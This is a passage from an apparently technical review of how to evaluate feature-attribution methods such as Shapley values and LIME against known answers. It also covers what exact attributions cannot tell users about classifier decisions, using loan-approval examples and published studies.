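The known answer can take three forms. The first is the list of features the classifier uses. If the loan classifier also received a postcode flag and ignored it, the list would include default history, income and debt, but not postcode. Leave-one-out gets this wrong for the approved applicant because it assigns 0 to both income and debt. The second is the exact value of a defined quantity, such as the Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The benchmarks of Shapley estimators used answers of this form. The third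 is the classifier's output on other inputs, which a good description of the classifier should help someone predict.

Prediction is the easiest of these to test on a real black box, because running the classifier gives the correct answers, but the test can fail to distinguish between different attributions. Suppose a reader adds up the attributions of the features that a new applicant has, and predicts approval if the total exceeds one half. Using Shapley values, leave-one-out values or equal shares of 1/3 each, the reader predicts seven of the eight possible applicants correctly. With either of the first two, the reader wrongly predicts approval for someone with only a clean default history. With equal shares, the error is predicting approval for someone with only a steady income and low debt. Predicting rejection every time gets five right.

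### Planted rules and the choice of truth

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, planted a rule with three features, each of which takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 when

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6$$

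A neural network trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, so it follows the rule closely. Explanations are still scored against the network instead of the rule, so that they aren't penalized for leaving out something the network failed to learn. A feature's true importance is the fall in the network's output when that feature drops by one step. The similarity score measures how much an explanation overlaps with these true importances, and 1 is a perfect match.

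| Method | What it compares the input with | Similarity to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Inputs a tiny distance away | 0.980 |
| LORE, which fits a small tree | Generated neighbours | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | All features at 0 | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks | All features at 0 | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | All features at 0 | 0.601 |
| LIME | All features at 0 | 0.560 |

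The ranking follows the middle column. The gradient measures nearly the same thing as the truth, and the four methods that use zeros as their reference all score about 0.6. For yes-or-no features, one step down means removal, so the "truth" for the loan applicant would be 1, 0 and 0. Exact Shapley values would score only 0.67 against that truth, although they contain no error. We also can't conclude much from this result about classifiers without gradients. Under the planted rule itself, a step of 0.01 changes the label only right beside the boundary, so nearly every input would have a true importance of zero for all three features.

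Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' test on time series is closer to a real black box. They drew artificial birds, turned each outline into a sequence of up to 1,251 distances from the bird's centre, and trained a classifier to tell 47 kinds apart. The classifier summarizes each sequence with thousands of random filters, some of which only count how often a signal is positive, so its gradient is of little use. They measured the true importance of a wing or a beak by erasing it from the drawing and recording how far the classifier's output fell. The classifier's low F1 score of 0.63 does not invalidate the test, because the true importances again came from its own outputs. RISE had the highest similarity to the true importances at 0.522, followed by LIME at 0.442, while KernelSHAP scored 0.007. They suggest that KernelSHAP failed because it treated every time step as a separate feature, but LIME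 did the same, so this cannot be the whole reason.

Taking the right answer from the planted rule is riskier. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) fits tree ensembles to 1,000 examples with four features, then explains the ensembles. For one rule, the benchmark sets the true importances at 4, 2, 1 and 0 for every input. LIME scored 0.99 on this rule and SHAP scored at most 0.24. On two other rules, with importances of 3, 3, 1 and 0, LIME scored 0.00 on one and about 0.26 on the other, while SHAP scored about 0.31 and 0.12, respectively.

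SHAP's low score on the first rule does not necessarily mean its values were wrong. In a linear model with weights 4, 2, 1 and 0, for example, someone below average on every feature gets only negative or zero SHAP values. Scoring everyone against one fixed list favours LIME, because such a list resembles the slopes of a linear fit. LIME's score of 0.00 did not vary between runs, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than a bad explanation.

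Accuracy does not always show whether a trained model follows its planted rule. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests attributions on a neural network, random label noise limits even a perfect model to about 84% accuracy on two of the tasks. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the problem by using handcrafted models, which need no training.

### Reading the answer off a glass-box model

Glass-box models allow the same comparison on real data. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used survey answers from 442,067 people in the United States to predict who had ever had a heart attack (*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*). One of their ten models was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per feature and some terms for pairs of features. It learns these from many small trees, so its output changes in steps rather than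 smoothly. Its accuracy matched that of the black-box models.

They ran KernelSHAP and LIME on this model and compared the feature rankings with the model's own global importances. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. KernelSHAP reached 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, or about 86% and 94% of pairs in the right order. LIME stayed at about 0.626, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it had. Its top ten features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 with the true top ten, which means that about six of the ten were right, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe roughly half as wrong.

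The samples are probably people whose explanations were averaged, because the same comparison gives a sample size for TreeSHAP, which does not sample coalitions. If so, the improvement from 0.724 to 0.870 shows that a global ranking needs many explained cases, but it does not show how many queries a single explanation needs.

LIME probably plateaus because its coefficients don't reflect how common a feature value is, not because of sampling error. The usual software for these models defines a feature's global importance as the average size of its contribution across people. In a purely additive model, exact SHAP values computed on the model's own scale equal those contributions, so averaging their sizes recovers the importances. A LIME coefficient instead compares people who share a value with people who don't. A rare condition with a strong effect therefore gets a large coefficient but a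 small global importance, and more samples would not close that gap.

### Rebuilding the classifier from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn explanations into predictions without a human reader. They explain many training examples. For each feature, they sort the examples into 20 bins by the feature's value and average its attributions within each bin, which gives a curve. To predict the classifier's output for a new input, they read each curve at the input's value for that feature and add the results. They fit only an overall level, because a flexible model trained on the attributions could learn things that the attributions do not contain. The score is $R^2$ against the classifier's outputs on unseen data.

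The tests compared SHAP, LIME and two methods that produce curves directly. One of the curve methods, partial dependence, sets a feature to each value in turn and averages the classifier's output over the data. The tests covered 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four types of model, including random forests and boosted trees.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of the classifier. For the loan classifier with all eight inputs equally likely, this summary is the equal-weight linear fit from before. Its $R^2$ is 0.73, the highest any additive explanation can reach there, and SHAP's averaged curves do equally well. On the independent synthetic data, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, as the theory predicts. On the real data, where features depend on one another, SHAP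 did best. Its curves average over people who have a given value, so they reflect some of the relations between features that partial dependence leaves out.

In a control, binning the classifier's raw outputs in the same way, without explanations, gave worse predictions than any of the explanation methods, so binning alone does not account for SHAP's success. But averaging within bins can cancel out errors in individual explanations. With 300 LIME explanations and 20 bins, each point on a curve averages about 15 people. A high score therefore supports the general pattern, but any one applicant's attribution could still be far off.

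### What happens when methods disagree

Users of a real black box usually don't know the right explanation, so many compare several methods instead. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists how they work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all of them thought the attribution values couldn't be compared between methods.

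Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top $k$ features of two explanations by the share that appear in both lists, the share that also have the same position, the share that also have the same sign, and the share that match on both position and sign. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, using rank correlation and the share of feature pairs in the same order.

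They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. The data were COMPAS criminal risk scores with seven features, German credit records with twenty, news sentences and photographs. Gradient methods cannot explain trees, so they compared only LIME and KernelSHAP on the random forests and boosted trees. They increased the number of samples until the explanations settled, so sampling error was not the main cause of disagreement. On COMPAS, KernelSHAP used all 128 coalitions of the seven features.

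For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on some defendants. On news sentences, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more on photographs divided into large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and 95% of top regions in common. Some of the overlap in top features on COMPAS means little, because two random lists of five features out of seven share 71% of their entries on average. Only an overlap well above 71% counts as agreement there.

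In a second study, 25 people, about half of them from industry, saw pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7%. Their most common reasons were that one method was better in theory or newer (33%) and that one explanation fitted their intuition (32%). Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The often-quoted figure of 86% who used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do combines the first two groups, a total of 12 people.

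Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods disagree more on complex models because each method is more likely to miss the true explanation in its own way. Sarpong and Commey reply that asking which of two methods is correct is usually the wrong question, since each satisfies different axioms. The loan applicant's leave-one-out and Shapley values support this view, since they differ even though both are exact.

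A less obvious case comes from a random forest for diabetes. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) explains a prediction by how much knowing a feature's value should change one's guess about the output. For a 30-year-old with a predicted risk of 0.235, this method found that age lowered the prediction, while SHAP found that age raised it. Both can be right, since 30-year-olds may tend to get low predictions because of their other features, even if setting this person's age to 30 raises the output.

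Disagreement reveals an error when two methods estimate the same quantity, with the same removal rule, background data and output. Suppose two programs each use 100 random orders to estimate the Shapley value for default history, and one returns 0.65 and the other 0.90. The difference is almost four standard errors, so either one program has a bug or there is an undocumented difference in their references. If a check of the settings shows that they match, more queries should bring the estimates together. If a gap remains, at least one program is wrong.

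### Do explanations help people predict the output?

People may learn more or less from an explanation than a formula extracts from it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations on 32 trained undergraduates, who gave 2,166 usable responses. In forward simulation, the students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs on new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with its output and predicted the classifier's output for an edited version of that input.

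Earlier experiments had often made the task too easy. A LIME explanation, for example, includes a predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation for the test input can read off the answer. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs. They also chose inputs on which the classifier was right half the time, so that knowing the true label did not help. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

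| Explanation | Film reviews | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Path to the nearest change of label | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Most similar typical example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Without explanations, the students answered correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. Only LIME on incomes produced a clear gain. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the same responses by type of test, typical examples also raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points. That makes two significant results out of 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The intervals are also wide, so the study may have been too small to detect other useful effects.

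Anchors did much worse here than in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, where students could decline to answer. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time. In one film review, the anchor was the word "bittersweet", which the edited version replaced with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and did not help students predict the new label. Students also could not tell which explanations were useful. On the income data, a rating of 5 out of 7 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points.

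Results on other tasks have been similarly discouraging. According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about it. More recent experiments separate the possible causes. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learn to predict a classifier from heatmaps that overlap the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, so the experiment can measure how much correctness matters to a reader. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people predict outputs with and without an explanation, then change one feature as little as possible to alter the output. The second task is closer to what a rejected applicant needs to do.

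Some researchers replace human participants with software. *CoAX* (2026) simulates 100 participants per condition, using a model of how people reason with explanations. Others use language models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these can answer without using the explanation. A language model that can work out the output from the input alone will score well even if the explanation is useless.

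### From known rules to an unknown classifier

A method has a real fault if it fails on a small known rule when judged by its own definition of importance. Success on such a rule is harder to generalize from. Many planted rules use independent features, and partial dependence's lead over SHAP on independent features disappeared on real data. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, tested attribution methods on eight image datasets and found that results from one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. Results may also depend on the type of model. *AGOP-IxG* cautions that its results for one neural network design may not apply to trees.

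Gevaert and colleagues recommend running a benchmark for each use, and an auditor with only query access can do a version of this. The auditor could take the background data intended for the real explanation, write several rules over the same columns, and explain those rules with the same method and query budget. The rules should include thresholds, features that can substitute for each other, such as income and debt, and a feature that the rule does not use but that correlates with one it does. Queries to a handwritten rule are free, so the auditor can repeat the test many times before paying to query the lender's classifier. The test would show whether the budget is large enough and whether correlations in the data distort the explanations. It could not show whether the lender's classifier contains a kind of rule that the auditor did not test.

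## What can an exact attribution still not tell its user?

Users can draw wrong conclusions from an attribution even when the auditor has run every query, which eliminates sampling error, and everyone agrees on the removal rule. They often want to know whether the output would change if one feature changed a little, or whether a feature made any difference to a particular decision. An exact Shapley value is not enough to answer either question. Researchers disagree about whether the problem is the Shapley value itself or how people read it.

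### The same number for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, meaning that its attributions add up to the model's output minus the output's background average. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP with marginal removal has both properties, and so does integrated gradients on suitably smooth models.

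For a model of the form $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the two properties leave only one possible attribution:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

This formula depends on the curve $f_j$ only through its height at the applicant's value and its average height over the background data. We can therefore draw any curve near the applicant's value and still get any attribution we like by raising or lowering the curve further away, which changes the average. The proof uses a straight line outside the neighbourhood, with a slope that gives the desired attribution.

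A model that rises near the applicant can therefore get the same attribution as one that falls. Any rule that uses only the attribution to tell the two apart gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. In the theorem's terms, the rule's worst-case success rates on rising models and on falling models add up to at most 1, a total the user could also reach by tossing a coin.

The theorem requires some background data outside the neighbourhood and a class of possible models that includes these piecewise-linear curves. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. The proof covers only marginal SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP.

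A worst case can differ greatly from the typical case, so they also study the average behavior of a simple family of models, $f(x)=ax^2-x$ at $x=1$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution and the background data have mean 0 and variance 0.75. The attribution is $0.25a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. Their signs disagree when $a$ lies between 1/2 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

### Step functions with equal attributions

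The theorem does not apply to a class that contains only step functions, such as decision trees, but the same problem is easy to construct with them. Suppose a classifier uses one feature, whose background values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the applicant's value is 0.1. All four functions below return 0.5 for any value under 0.2.

| Function | Output from 0.2 up to 0.6 | Output from 0.6 to 1 | Average output | Attribution at 0.1 | Effect of raising 0.1 to 0.2 |
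|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| g | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Falls by 0.5 |
| h | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Rises by 0.5 |
| k | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | None |

Each of the two upper intervals holds a fifth of the background data, so the low and high outputs of g cancel in the average. An attribution of 0 can therefore mean no effect, a fall or a rise. The functions f and k behave identically for any value below 0.6, but their attributions differ.

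Hard labels have the same problem. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000. One lender approves everyone who earns at least 50,000, and a subsidised scheme approves everyone who earns between 15,000 and 65,000. Both approve half of all applicants, so the attribution for an applicant who earns 60,000 is 0.5 in both cases. If that applicant got a pay rise of 10,000, the lender would still approve them, but the subsidised scheme would reject them.

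The queries used to compute the attribution contain information that the attribution leaves out. f returns 0.5 for every background value, while g returns 0.5 for 60% of them, 0 for 20% and 1 for 20%. The contributions average 0 in both cases, but their standard deviation is 0 for f and 0.32 for g. If a report gave this spread next to the average, the user could tell that the feature matters somewhere, but not where. For example, moving g's two steps to values below zero would leave the spread unchanged and make any increase from 0.1 harmless.

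### Tests on trained networks

Trained models might be better behaved than constructed ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on five tables of data and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test examples with each. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example in which one feature varied by up to a tenth of its range in either direction. They then tried to answer two questions from the attributions:

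- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it? This is the recourse question, which a rejected applicant might ask.
- Does the output respond unusually strongly to the feature? An auditor might ask this about a feature that the model should ignore.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On some tabular datasets, gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME without bins did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

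SHAP's failure on the recourse question is probably due partly to the test's rule for using attributions, which was that raising a feature helps if its attribution exceeds a threshold, whatever the feature's value. That rule fails even for a linear model. Suppose a score rises by 0.01 for every thousand of income and the average income is 50,000. An applicant earning 42,000 gets an attribution of −0.08 and one earning 60,000 gets 0.10, although both would gain from earning more. Someone who knows the average can recover the 0.01 by dividing each attribution by the applicant's income minus the average, in thousands. The rule may also explain why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No value lies below the minimum, so a feature that always helps when raised never gets a negative attribution.

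The test is still a fair study of practice, because people do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 *Nature* study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, which concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on patients' survival.

The gradient's success on their tables doesn't carry over to forests, where it is zero almost everywhere.

### Asking the classifier directly

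One query at 0.2 shows whether raising the feature from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the output. Finding out whether *any* change within a range has an effect takes more queries, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many for one case. Their example has ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, and each can change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is 1-Lipschitz, so its output never changes by more than the largest change in any feature. The user wants to distinguish features with no effect from those that can change the output by at least 0.01.

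The test queries random combinations of changes and flags the pixels if any query changes the output. It never flags pixels that have no effect, so its specificity is perfect. For $n$ queries and $p$ features, with $\delta$ for the largest input change, $\varepsilon$ for the output change and $L$ for the Lipschitz constant, they give the sensitivity as

$$1-\Bigl(1-\bigl(\tfrac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\bigr)^{p}\Bigr)^{n}$$

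They summarize this as over 90% sensitivity with roughly 20,000 queries. The formula itself gives 88% for 20,000 and reaches 90% at about 22,000.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the largest effect lies well inside the tested range, with detectable changes on every side. Suppose instead that the effect peaks when all ten pixels change by the full 0.05. The output then changes only if every pixel is within 0.01 of its limit. A random query meets this condition with probability $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, so 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of 0.2%.

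A grid avoids this. Testing each pixel at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range puts some query within 0.01 of every possible peak, so testing all $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations detects any such effect with certainty. Three queries are enough for a single feature. For 20 features that change together, the same grid has 3.5 billion points, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no query-based method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

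Trees and rule lists are not Lipschitz, since their output can jump, so a narrow band can fall between the points of any grid. Wide bands are still easy to find. The function g returns a different output on half of the range from 0.1 to 0.3, so seven random queries there would have a 99% chance of detecting the change.

### A feature that ranks first and changes nothing

A different objection concerns features that make no difference to the decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a feature as relevant to a decision if at least one sufficient reason contains it, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal label-changing set. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the decision or to change it, so one might expect its Shapley value to be zero, or at least small.

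Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a decision tree for which this fails. It has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 when the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. A lender might use such a tree to send an application to manual review (output 1) if the applicant is a new customer and has exactly one of three warning signs. The applicant in question is new and has no warning signs, so avoids review.

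The only sufficient reason is the absence of all three warning signs, which rules out a review for new and existing customers alike, so being a new customer is irrelevant. For the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang treat all 16 inputs as equally likely. The average output depends on whether the coalition fixes the applicant's customer status and how many of the three absences it fixes.

| Absent warning signs kept | Average output, status removed | Average output, status kept | Contribution of status |
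|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value of customer status is the mean of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. All four attributions must add up to 0 − 3/16, so each of the three absent warning signs gets −23/192, or about −0.12. Customer status therefore has the largest attribution in absolute value, even though it is the irrelevant feature.

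*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of the opposite. The output is 1 whenever the first of two features is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −0.5 if the second is 0 and 1.5 if the second is 1. In the case to be explained, both features are 1. The first feature guarantees the output by itself, so only that feature is relevant. Adding it to the empty coalition raises the average from 0.75 to 1, and adding it after the second feature lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, in the same way that hid the steps of g, so the first feature's Shapley value is 0, while the irrelevant second feature gets 0.25.

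Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one on at least one of the 16 possible inputs. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature outranks every other feature on at least one input. Based on their counts, these problems occur in at most 10% and 0.16% of all decisions, where a decision is one function applied to one input. Most of these functions look nothing like a trained classifier, so none of these percentages estimates how often the problems occur in practice.

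Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that an irrelevant feature can rank first in functions with any number of features from four upwards. They also prove that an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in a large number of functions, but the number they guarantee is a vanishing share of all functions. NeurIPS rejected that paper in 2023, while *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of the paper with the decision tree. Létoffé and colleagues answer the possible objection that such examples are artificial with continuous and even arbitrarily differentiable functions in which a relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one does not.

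### Two measures or one mistake?

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the reply that attribution and relevance are simply different measures. It points out that, for the same classifier, a crucial feature can have a Shapley value of 0 while a feature that serves no purpose has the largest value.

The reply is stronger than that suggests. Relevance correctly shows that this applicant would not have gone to review as an existing customer. The Shapley value reflects a different fact, that being new doubles the probability of review from 3/16 to 3/8 if nothing else is known about the applicant. The tree does use the feature, since an applicant with one warning sign goes to review only if new. The feature's non-zero value also breaks no axiom. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves the guarantee of a zero value, which covers only features that never change any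 output. A wide divergence between two measures does not show that either is wrong about what it measures.

The objection is much stronger against what people say about Shapley values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a contribution of 0. Most readers would take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained, and the tree is a counterexample to that reading. The promise holds only for features that have no influence on any prediction. The attribution is correct, but a lender would misreport it by telling this applicant that customer status was the most important factor in the decision.

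### Testing the corrected scores

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) keep the Shapley value but replace the value function, which they consider the source of the problem. One of their replacements scores each output as 1 if it matches the output being explained and 0 otherwise, then averages as usual. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) calls this a workaround for some of the limitations. The replacement needs no extra queries, and it corrects the two-feature example, giving the relevant feature 1/2 and the irrelevant one 0. It does not help with the decision tree, where customer status still ranks first. With only two labels, matching the label 0 turns every output into 1 minus itself, so the Shapley values change sign but keep their sizes.

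Another replacement uses sufficiency directly:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if keeping } S \text{ guarantees the label}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the tree, only coalitions that keep all three absent warning signs have a value of 1, so customer status gets 0 and each absent sign gets 1/3. An irrelevant feature always gets 0, because adding it can never turn an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one.

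For the approved applicant in the small loan classifier, the corrected scores are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Each feature can only help, so setting the removed features to 0 already tests the worst case. Outsiders can use the same shortcut if a lender guarantees that improving a feature never hurts an application. They can then check whether a coalition is sufficient with one query that sets every removed feature to its worst value.

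Without such a guarantee, the corrected score is hard to obtain from queries, because queries usually cannot prove that a set of fixed features is sufficient. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) requires only a way to decide this, and presents that requirement as modest. One can instead use a sample of the classifier's behaviour and count a set as sufficient if no sampled input contradicts it, but a small gap in the sample can change the scores a lot. For example, if the sample for the tree contains every input except the new customer with only the first warning sign, the absence of the other two signs looks sufficient, and the score for the first sign drops from 1/3 to 0.

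The corrected score also does not reflect how common the exceptions are. Suppose a lender approves anyone with no recent default, except the one person in a thousand who works in a blacklisted occupation. Half of all people have no recent default, independently of occupation. For an approved applicant, both features are needed to guarantee approval, so each gets a corrected score of 1/2. Ordinary Shapley values with marginal removal are 0.49975 for default history and 0.00075 for occupation. The ordinary values are more useful to an applicant who wants to know what set them apart from other people, while the corrected ones are more useful to a lawyer looking for every condition of approval.

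For a classifier that returns scores, the user must also choose how large a change counts as a different output. With a tolerance below 0.5, the feature's corrected score is 0 for f and 1 for g, h and k. This separates the function that ignores the feature from those that use it, which the ordinary attribution could not do. But g and k get the same score, although only g responds to a small increase in the feature.

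### Matching the question to the method

An attribution is useful for dividing a difference in score among features, for example to explain why one applicant scored 0.3 above the average. No single query can do this, because the division depends on how the features act together. Most questions about a particular change are better answered by querying the model.

| User's question | Method | Limit with queries alone |
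|---|---|---|
| What put my score above the average? | Shapley values with that average as the reference | Sampling error |
| Would I still be approved if I earned 2,000 less? | One query | None, if the output is deterministic |
| Could any drop in income of up to 5,000 lead to rejection? | A grid of queries | Narrow bands can escape it, unless more income never hurts |
| Does the classifier use my postcode? | Pairs of inputs that differ only in postcode | A different output proves use; equal outputs do not prove the opposite |
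| Which facts guarantee my approval? | A sufficient reason | Proof takes every completion, a guarantee from the lender or the model itself |

For the postcode question, the two approaches can share the same queries. With marginal removal, every step of permutation sampling compares two inputs that differ in one feature, which is the kind of pair the auditor needs. If the classifier returns different outputs for any pair, it uses that feature, even if the feature's contributions later cancel to zero. An auditor who saves these pairs can answer the question without further queries.

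Attributions are also useful before a user has a precise question. With 79 features, a user cannot test every combination of changes, but ranking the features by attribution suggests which to test first. Since a feature can have a large effect and an attribution of zero, the features to test should also include those whose contributions vary widely. The user can then query the classifier about the changes that matter, such as correcting a mistaken debt figure.
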